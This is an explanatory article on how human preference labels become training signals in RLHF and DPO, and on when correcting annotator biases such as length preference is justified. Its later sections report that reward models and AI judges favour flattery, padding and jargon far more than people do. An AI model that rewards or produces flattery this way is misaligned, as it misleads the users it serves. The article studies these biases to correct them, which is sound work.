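# Correcting biases in human preference data: when changing what people said they prefer is justified

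## How a human choice becomes a training signal

Developers train AI language models partly on human preferences. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks one, and many thousands of these choices steer the model towards the kind of answer people pick. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

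People's choices also follow patterns that have little to do with the quality of an answer. People tend to prefer longer answers, tidy formatting and answers that agree with them, and a model trained on their choices can acquire the same tendencies in a stronger form. Researchers call many of these patterns biases and have developed methods to correct them. Every such method changes how a person's stated preference affects training. A correction may undo a mistake that the person would want undone, or it may replace the person's taste with the designer's. Telling which has happened requires knowing the steps between a choice and a trained model.

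### The choice and its label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator. One answer takes 60 words: starch recrystallises faster at refrigerator temperatures, so it is better to keep the loaf in a bread bin or freeze it. The other takes 180 words to give the same explanation and advice, because it also restates the question, adds general remarks about storing food and closes with a summary. An annotator, a person who compares or rates model responses, reads both and chooses the longer one.

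*Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language preference data, found that human annotators tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was pronounced. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF course gives a similar example, in which an annotator ranks the bare answer "Paris" below a sentence that also mentions the Eiffel Tower.

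The choice becomes a preference label, a record that the annotator chose the long response over the short one for this prompt. Many interfaces also collect a grade ("much better", "slightly better") or a written note. But developers commonly reduce the grades to a binary signal before training, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, and the standard training formulas don't use the annotator's reasons. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred the response to the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French government-backed site where users vote between two anonymous answers, also distinguishes a ranking by preference from a measure of factual accuracy.

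The annotator is often not the user. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to infer what the writer of each prompt had wanted. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

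### From labels to a reward

To learn from labels, developers need a rule that connects choices with quality. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of a preference a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

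If the long bread answer has a reward of 2.0 and the short one 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks the long answer is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 69%. Equal rewards would give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both rewards would not change it.

A reward model, usually an adapted language model, outputs such a number for any response. Developers fit it by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all labels, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. With the rewards above, the bread label contributes a loss of 0.37, and a training step on that label alone would widen the gap in favour of the long answer. Labels that favour the shorter answer in similar pairs would narrow it. If annotators pick the longer answer in 69 of 100 pairs like this one, a gap of 0.8 fits them best.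 Reward models still predict individual choices imperfectly. Those of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of choices by annotators new to them.

Bias enters through an assumption of the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a noisy but unbiased measurement of a difference in quality (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026, *BA-DPO*). Random errors cancel out over many labels, but a shared preference for longer responses ends up in the reward, along with everything else that influenced the annotators' choices.

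### From a reward to a changed model

Researchers call the language model under training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. In the classic pipeline the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scores are reliable only for text that resembles what the reward model trained on. Developers therefore add a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

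$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The exact solution makes $\pi(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The odds of the long bread answer against the short one are then the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{0.8/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.2 at $\beta = 1$ and nearly 3,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training may not reach this optimum, but the formula shows how a preference that annotators expressed in 69 of 100 cases can lead the policy to choose the long answer over the short one almost every time.

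Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. They solved the same equation for the reward. To get the reward of a response, divide the policy's probability for it by the reference model's, take the logarithm, multiply by $\beta$, and add a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is expensive to compute, but it cancels, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, known as DPO:

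$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big], \qquad u = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so $u = 0$ and the loss on the bread label is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the long answer and halves that of the short one, with $\beta = 0.1$, $u$ rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-u)$. The weight starts at one half and shrinks as the policy comes to rank the pair as the annotator did. DPO has no explicit reward, but the log ratio between the policy and the reference model plays the same role, so DPO also passes annotators' shared preference for longer answers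 on to the policy.

### Where models stand in for annotators

People make only some of the judgements in this pipeline. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses that no annotator has read. Developers also prompt language models to act as judges and write preference labels. Both the reward models and the AI judges are annotator models. It is not publicly known how much the newest systems rely on them; Lambert calls the exact balance between human and AI preference data unknown.

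*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of labeling preferences by how often each agreed with a reference set of human labels. A language model working alone agreed with 75% of the uncontroversial labels and 63% of the potentially controversial ones. People without AI tools agreed with 81% and 76%, and people working with a language model and a step that retrieved relevant examples agreed with 93% and 84%. The model alone fell furthest behind people on subjective questions, where no fact can settle the preference. Annotator models can also have biases that the people they imitate do not share, and correcting those biases does not override anyone's preferences.

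### Five places to intervene

A designer who thinks the bread label gives too much credit to padding can change any of five things: the question annotators are asked, the selection of annotators and labels, the labels themselves, the training objective, or the trained reward model.

A designer can change the question before annotators produce any labels. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted the passages they liked and disliked, gave reasons, and only then chose a response. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators received reference notes and scored each response for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the two. An annotator who works through the bread answers this way has to decide what she thinks of the padding, and she may choose the short answer as a result. If she still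 chooses the long one, the designer has more reason to believe that she prefers it.

The wording of a question can also affect which answer people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of routes through a simple driving game and tried to change how they expressed their preferences without changing their underlying goals. Changing only the wording had a significant effect in some settings but not others. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), 259 participants compared videos of a simulated self-driving car, and their preferences changed with what the researchers had led them to believe about the car's abilities. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accordingly regard labels as survey measurements, not as observations of a stable underlying preference. In the bread example,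 asking "Which answer explains this without wasted words?" would probably reverse the label, but only because the designer had chosen wording that favored the other answer.

Selection works on labels that people have already given. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use stored information about a user, dropped 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Ten participants repeated their judgements three days later and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Because the "slightly better" judgements proved unstable, the study tested models only on the "much better" ones. Under that rule, the bread label would be kept only if the annotator had judged one answer "much better". If the label is dropped, this pair won't train the model either for or against length.

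Automatic filters need no second session with the annotator. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The most consistent method used a committee of six public reward models and removed a label when a majority of them scored the rejected response higher. Whether this method kept the bread label would depend on how those six models score padding.

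Relabelling uses the same kind of verdict to reverse the record, which would then falsely state that the annotator chose the 60-word answer. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on a full set of human labels and flipped those that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and 20% in a dataset of summaries. DPO worked better on the relabelled data than on the original data. Yeh and Li tried nearly the same method on the Anthropic data, and the trained model's average score fell from 6.00 to 5.25. When they used the committee to identify suspect labels in a safety dataset, removing those labels raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48, while flipping them lowered it to 3.18.

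Yeh and Li examined 50 suspect labels from another dataset and found one likely reason that reversing such labels can fail. Many of the labels compared two poor answers to a vague prompt, so neither order would be useful, and some labels were already correct. However, their scores came from another reward model, and they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for which labels are wrong.

Objective modification leaves the record as it is and changes how much training learns from it. The designer names a declared attribute, which is a feature such as length whose influence training should discount. Ferrara and colleagues count a response as long if it has at least 1.5 times the words of its partner, so the 180-word answer qualifies. Their method estimates a number $\theta$ for the annotators' bias towards long responses. The weight of an update becomes $\sigma(-u-\theta)$ when the annotator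 chose the long response over the short one, and $\sigma(-u+\theta)$ when she chose the short one. With $\theta = 1$, the bread label starts at a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the annotator's vote still counts for the long answer, but at roughly half strength. The opposite choice would have started at 0.73. A discount in the objective may not remove the whole effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier DPO variant with a length penalty in which length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings.

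The last option is to let the reward model learn the bias and correct its scores afterwards. The crudest version subtracts a fixed amount for length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a deduction of 0.001 per character as a baseline. At six characters a word, the long bread answer has 720 extra characters, so its lead shrinks by 0.72 from 0.8 to 0.08. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers it drops from 69% to 52%. The paper's own method estimates the deduction from the average score of responses of similar length. It assumes that longer responses are on average no better than shorter ones. Where extra words usually add information, the method lowers the scores of long answers too much.

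Other researchers change the reward model's internal activations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds directions that encode a bias and projects them out, and *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses style-related features during scoring, without retraining. For the bread pair, either method would need a direction or feature that tracks padding and little else.

Any of the five interventions can produce a model that gives the 60-word answer, but the annotator might not approve of the correction. Perhaps she skimmed both responses, mistook length for thoroughness, and would choose differently on a second reading. Or perhaps she likes to have a question restated and the advice summed up at the end, in which case the correction overrides her preference in favour of someone else's taste for brevity. Her label is the same in both cases, and a designer who can discount a taste for length can discount other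 tastes the same way. Which of these interventions recover what the annotator wanted, and which substitute another judgement for hers?

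## Systematic bias, random error, disagreement and absent opinions

Whether a correction recovers what annotators wanted depends on what produced their labels. Suppose 100 annotators compare the two bread answers and 69 choose the long one. Perhaps all 100 prefer the long answer and 31 chose the short one by mistake, which is random error. Perhaps 69 like to have a question restated and summed up while 31 like brevity, which is disagreement. Perhaps 38 prefer the long answer and the other 62 have no opinion and pick at random, 31 each way. Or the group may be one that would split evenly after a careful reading, but 19 people who would have chosen the short answer mistook length for thoroughness. This is systematic bias, an error that pushes labels in one direction.

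Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is 0.8 in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Collecting more labels is enough to deal with random error, because the better-liked answer still gets the most votes as long as annotators err less than half the time. If the bias is systematic, more labels only make the wrong figure more precise, so the designer has to change the question or discount the cause of the bias. Disagreement isn't an error, and the designer has to decide whose taste the model should serve or let each user choose. When people have no opinion, their labels don't show what they value, and the designer can leave them out.

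Asking the same annotators again would distinguish some of these cases. If all 100 have settled tastes, all of them repeat their choice. If 62 are guessing, about 69 repeat it, made up of the 38 with an opinion and half of the guessers. If each annotator picks the wrong response by mistake 31% of the time, about 57 repeat their choice. But people who mistake length for thoroughness may well make the same mistake again, so repeating the question can miss a systematic bias.

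### Answers without opinions

Political scientists encountered the problem of absent opinions long before AI developers did. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when coin tosses would have produced 10. People's first answers predicted their third about as well as their second answers did, whereas if they had been changing their minds gradually, the second should have been the better predictor.

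Converse explained this by proposing that some respondents had fixed views and the rest answered at random. This model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, but fitted the others somewhat less well. If it held for the typical question, only about 30% of respondents would have had a fixed view, since half of the other 70% would match their earlier answer by chance. A quarter of those answering at random would give the same answer three times in a row, so consistency alone cannot prove that a particular person has an opinion.

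Badly written questions could not be the whole explanation for the unstable answers. Converse found that people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions.

Other people do weigh the options, but how they are asked changes the weights. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviewed experiments on this effect, including one in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose about equally often between a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and one with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the other one, probably because naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. When experimenters replaced money with prizes such as a dinner for two, such reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

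These reversals do not average out, because a given format shifts most people's answers in the same direction. Annotators might therefore rank the same two answers differently on a rating scale than in a direct comparison. This leaves open whether either result reflects a true preference.

### A taxonomy for annotators

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply both lines of research to preference data. They sort responses by what produced them and propose a test and a treatment for each type.

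| Response | What produces it | Warning sign or test | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but the task demands an answer | Different answers to the same item at different times | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator builds a judgement from whatever stands out at the moment | Different answers to the same content in other words | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
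| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the response, the task or the scale | Answers that change with the order of presentation; high scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | Consistent answers across all these tests | Train on it and represent differences between people |

The test over time is simple to state. For an annotator $a$ and a set $X$ of repeated items, it is the share of items on which two scores lie within a tolerance $\tau$, for example 15 points on a 100-point scale:

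$$\mathrm{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,t_1) - r_a(x,t_2)| \le \tau\,\big]$$

With two-way choices, a share near one half suggests guessing.

None of these tests detects what psychologists call measurement non-invariance, where people attach different meanings to the same question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently and still disagree about every response, although they might agree if they were judging the same thing. A developer who mistook this for a difference in values might build a personalised model for each annotator when a clearer question would have been enough. To detect the problem, researchers have to interview annotators or check statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

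### Scores that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants rated chatbot responses without guidelines on what makes a response good. Of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those pairs contained the same response word for word, and in 44 of them it also came from the same model. Scores in these 44 pairs, the cleanest cases, differed by 35 points on average. One person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the response 10, 50 and 100.

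Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The greeting was a non-attitude. One person scored a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. This was a constructed preference, because a reader can see the answer as balanced or as evasive. A response that only repeated the user's words scored 91 and 50, which suggests the annotator had not read it properly.

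The scores did change, but the reasons given for the changes are the researchers' interpretation. They judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and decided that no one could for greetings and thanks. This coding method largely explains why all 18 cases of that kind counted as non-attitudes. The sample also contains only inconsistent cases, so the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among annotators. In addition, the researchers did not match the rest of the conversation. One person scored the same reply to a thank-you for helpful advice at both 100 and 50, and may have been scoring the advice.

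The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which they considered equivalent. In one of these three, the first prompt asked how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asked how to raise its output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater gave the first 100 and the second 0. Across the three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The share ranged from 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the reactor prompts.

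In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse. Raters put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. On the reactor pair, even the group averages differed, at 80 and 65. The wording may have swayed many raters in the same direction, which would be a systematic bias, or they may have thought ignoring alarms was more reckless. A swing from 100 to 0 is hard to defend either way, but a moderate gap might be a considered judgement.

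### Are consistent raters more correct?

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what happens if developers drop the inconsistent raters. For this they used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated, for each rater and each theme with at least five prompts,

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random}}$$

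A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than raters above it, and the ratio correlated at −0.65 with a rater's mean score. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, and that filtering them out flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

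The 13.2-point gap is between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. The verdicts come from a simulation that took the majority vote of five raters at a time, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Verdicts changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 (7.3%) when only the less consistent half did. The published 18.6% matches the sum of the two, 28 prompts, although no developer would apply both filters. Many of the prompts are borderline by design, so using a random half of the raters would probably change some verdicts too, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

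Are the consistent raters right, or do they merely have less room to vary? Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, in *Sidelining the Mean* (2018), showed that on a scale with fixed ends the possible variability depends on the average. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, give a formula for the largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0 to $k$ with mean $\bar{x}$:

$$s_{\max} = k\sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad p = \bar{x}/k$$

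Someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful can show little inconsistency, because a rater's average limits their standard deviation. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation can be at most 50 when the average is 50, 30 when it is 90, and zero when it is 100.

The inconsistency ratio partly corrects for this, since a strict rater's scores also vary less across the whole dataset. But the correction is incomplete. For example, two raters might agree on the order of 15 prompts, five on a mild theme and five on each of two severe themes. The lenient rater gives the mild prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and those in each severe theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The strict rater would add 40 points to every score, but the scale ends at 100, so each severe theme gets one 90 and four 100s. Averaged over the three themes, the ratio is 0.31 for the lenient rater and 0.23 for the strict one, who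 looks more consistent only because of the ceiling. With two mild themes and one severe theme, the strict rater's average would be 0.35 and the lenient rater's still 0.31.

The ceiling can therefore make strict raters look more or less consistent, depending on the mix of themes. Mestdagh and colleagues recommend dividing variability by its maximum possible value at the observed mean. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report that correction, so it is unclear how much of their correlation the ceiling explains.

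A more serious weakness is that the ratio counts discernment as inconsistency. Li and colleagues built their prompts from versions that ran from benign to clearly harmful, so one theme can contain both mild and grave requests. A careful rater should score these differently. Ghafouri and colleagues expect this in their comparison of pairs, where a rater counts as consistent for scoring a request for pupils' personal details more than 15 points above a question about how a school records grades. If both prompts belong to the same theme, the same gap raises the rater's inconsistency ratio. A rater who gave every privacy question 90 without reading past the topic would appear consistent.

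The result shows that raters who give similar scores to prompts on the same theme also tend to be stricter, but it doesn't show that the lenient raters were confused. Ghafouri and colleagues write that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for validity, and they leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

### When dropping annotators changes the verdict

Filters that look for unusual annotators have a similar problem. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested several on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had already identified the spammers (19 of 123 annotators in one and 40 of 207 in the other). Instead of spammers, the filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. When they removed more, the average label moved away from the genuine annotators'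 average. Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else, and the recognisable ones tended to give the same answer repeatedly, which would also let them pass a test that repeats questions.

People sometimes disagree even when they have clearly read the same thing. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on which annotators disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive. Most pairs who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words to justify their choice, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They had evidently read the post but disagreed about when offensive language becomes hateful. Dropping the outvoted annotator in these cases would discard a judgement about what counts as hate.

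Safety judgements can differ between groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models fitted to the safety judgements of separate demographic groups with a model fitted to majority labels, and found content that particular groups considered harmful and the majority did not. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. *NUTMEG* (2025) offers an alternative to dropping annotators by estimating how competent each one is while allowing subpopulations to differ systematically, so that a minority's shared view need not count as error.

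Removing annotators removes noise from the data when the evidence against them does not depend on which answer they favoured. Such evidence includes failing attention checks and giving the same item very different scores on different occasions. To detect this inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But removing annotators because they are lenient or disagree with colleagues mainly changes the verdict.

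Even a sound filter can change the results, so developers should check how scores change when raters are removed. If the removed raters were guessing across the whole scale, their scores would average near the middle on every prompt, and removing them would raise the average scores for harmful prompts and lower those for harmless ones. If scores rise on nearly all prompts, the filter has probably kept raters who apply a stricter standard, and developers need a separate reason to prefer that standard.

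### An error that everyone shares

Filters flag annotators who contradict themselves or their colleagues, so they miss an error that a whole workforce shares. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that working conditions could cause such an error. Annotators under sustained strain, for example after long exposure to material about violence or self-harm, might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation over responses that move on to advice. Unlike a stable preference, this one would change when the annotator was rested.

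A modest shift in people's choices under strain could survive averaging. Let $f$ be the fraction of labels that people give under strain and $\delta$ the amount by which strain changes the probability of choosing the comforting response. The overall probability then changes by $f\delta$. If a fifth of labels are affected and the change is 15 percentage points, the overall shift is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which turns an even split into 53 to 47. The reward gap grows from zero to $\log(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12. With a weak penalty for leaving the reference model ($\beta = 0.1$), this gap more than triples the odds of the comforting response in the optimal policy.

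Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. If annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of labels is the actual number divided by $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$. A thousand annotators with one label each then provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The standard error of an even split rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, far more than the 3-point shift a researcher would be looking for. The correlation does not change the size of the shift, which would exist even if all annotators worked independently.

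All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis, and nobody has measured $f$, $\delta$ or the correlation among people who label preferences. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see a lot of disturbing material and get little support. Testing the most direct prediction, that a taste for unconditional validation grows with cumulative exposure, requires records that only AI companies and their contractors hold. The pilot study they outline would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, to check whether their measures of emotional style work. It could not show that strain caused any difference, so they also suggest comparing annotators' ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. That experiment would need ethical review because it could distress the participants.

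## Biases of human annotators and artefacts of the models that imitate them

An error that all annotators share is hard to find in their labels, because researchers usually have no better record of what the annotators wanted. Errors in annotator models are easier to find, because the models are meant to reproduce people's choices and can be checked against them. Suppose most readers of the two bread answers choose the short one, but a reward model scores the long one higher. The model has mispredicted their choice, whether or not padding is bad, and correcting it brings training closer to what people chose. If the readers themselves choose the long answer, a designer who marks it down has to justify using a standard other than their choices.

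An artefact is a pattern in an annotator model's judgements that the people it imitates do not share, or share much less. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) defines an AI judge's bias in nearly the same way, as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share".

Human labels have an outside standard of this kind only when the question has a factual answer. A label that ranks a wrong sum above a right one is wrong however many annotators agree with it. The research platform Prolific reports an experiment that compared people's overall ratings with separate annotations of errors and found that the ratings gave too little weight to factual mistakes. Facts can't settle the choice between the two bread answers, because both give the same correct explanation and there is no correct amount of summary.

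### Changing one feature at a time

Ordinary preference labels don't reliably show why a person or a model prefers something. Longer answers often contain more information, for example, so a model that prefers them may be responding to the information rather than the length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by making pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature. They studied length, structure (chiefly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

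To test length on the bread question, a researcher would tell GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to lengthen an ordinary answer without changing anything else, and then to shorten the longer version. The researcher would compare these two rewrites and ignore the original, because rewriting can have side effects, such as smoother wording, and this way both responses have them. Researchers call such pairs counterfactual because each response shows what the other would have looked like with more or less of the feature.

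For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain judged length, structure, jargon and flattery. The vagueness pairs were answers to technical research questions, so three of the paper's authors judged them, and the human standard for vagueness is therefore their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four reward models and to three language models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

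They used two measures. Let $m_i$ be 1 if a model prefers the version with more of the feature in pair $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $h_i$ record the human majority's choice in the same way. Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

The paper's second measure is miscalibration. A model can match people on skew and still often disagree with them. For example, both may choose the flattering version half the time, but in different pairs.

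### What people and models chose

Averaged over the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. On flattery, people split about evenly, while the AI judges chose the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it somewhat less often than people did, so the excess preference for flattery in this experiment was an artefact of the judges alone.

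Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between how much of a feature a response had and whether it was chosen. A positive correlation means that the response with more of the feature tended to be chosen. The average over the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. For length alone, it was −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the model.

The human majority is itself uncertain, so the 39.4% is not the models' error rate. On pairs with a clear winner, an average of 71.9% of annotators sided with the majority for length and 74.1% for flattery. Three people choosing by coin toss would average 75%, since at least two of them always agree, though votes for a tie can lower the figure. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%). The majority on a single length or flattery pair is therefore weak evidence of what readers in general prefer,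 and no model could match it consistently. The skew is more reliable because it pools all the pairs, but random votes move it towards 50%. For length, this would make people look more tolerant of padding than they are.

People do not avoid longer answers in ordinary comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that a language model told to prefer longer responses reproduces 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. But when GPT-4o was told to make answers longer and add nothing else, people chose the longer version only a third of the time. The most likely explanation is that people value the information that usually comes with length, while reward models have learned to score length itself.

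Newer votes fit this reading. Prolific's report *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026) analysed about 50,000 votes between pairs of models, using a language model to score the conversations for features such as verbosity and flattery. After adjusting for the two models' overall strength, the researchers found that a response one standard deviation more verbose than its rival had 0.96 times the odds of winning, or a 49% chance in an otherwise even contest. The same advantage in achieving the user's goal multiplied the odds by 1.28 (a 56% chance), and in flattery by 1.12 (53%).

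People thus reward flattery slightly, and an annotator model that rewards it to the same degree imitates them correctly. But without controlling for model strength, the multiplier for flattery rises from 1.12 to 1.33. A reward model trained on pooled votes could therefore learn to reward flattery more than people do when the pair of models being compared is held fixed. These estimates depend on the language model that scored the features, which may classify flattery differently than people would.

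### When people lean the same way

Lists are a harder case because people like them too. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which all four of their reward models were trained on. When only one of the two responses was structured, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. They attribute these choices to human annotators, but most of the collection's labels did not come from people.

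*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of every label in its 81,973 pairs. The reward model ArmoRM supplied 73% of them and GPT-4 another 10%. People supplied the remaining 17%, but nearly half of those pairs concern safety, where a fixed rule ranked refusals above compliance for harmful prompts and below it for harmless ones. Only about 9% of all the pairs rest on human ratings of helpfulness. If the 2,500 pairs resemble the whole collection, the 65.5% mainly reflects other models' choices.

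The rewritten pairs are better evidence about people. On these pairs, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and people chose it about equally often, so the models did not exaggerate the human preference for structure. Disagreement was also lower than for any other feature, at 12.6%.

Other comparisons do show models exaggerating human biases. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared human votes from Chatbot Arena with labels from GPT-4. Both favoured longer responses, bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. The votes and labels covered different prompts and responses, so the difference in strength is only approximate.

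Soumik gave two people and five AI judges the same 30 pairs of texts. Each pair had identical content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bullets and bold text. The people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Four of the AI judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. One of the two people was Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that neither had much of a preference.

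Estimates of the human preference for structure therefore range from 57% to about 90%. The experiments differ in how they changed the answers as well as in their annotators. Soumik changed only the formatting, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer "more structured", which may also have improved its organisation.

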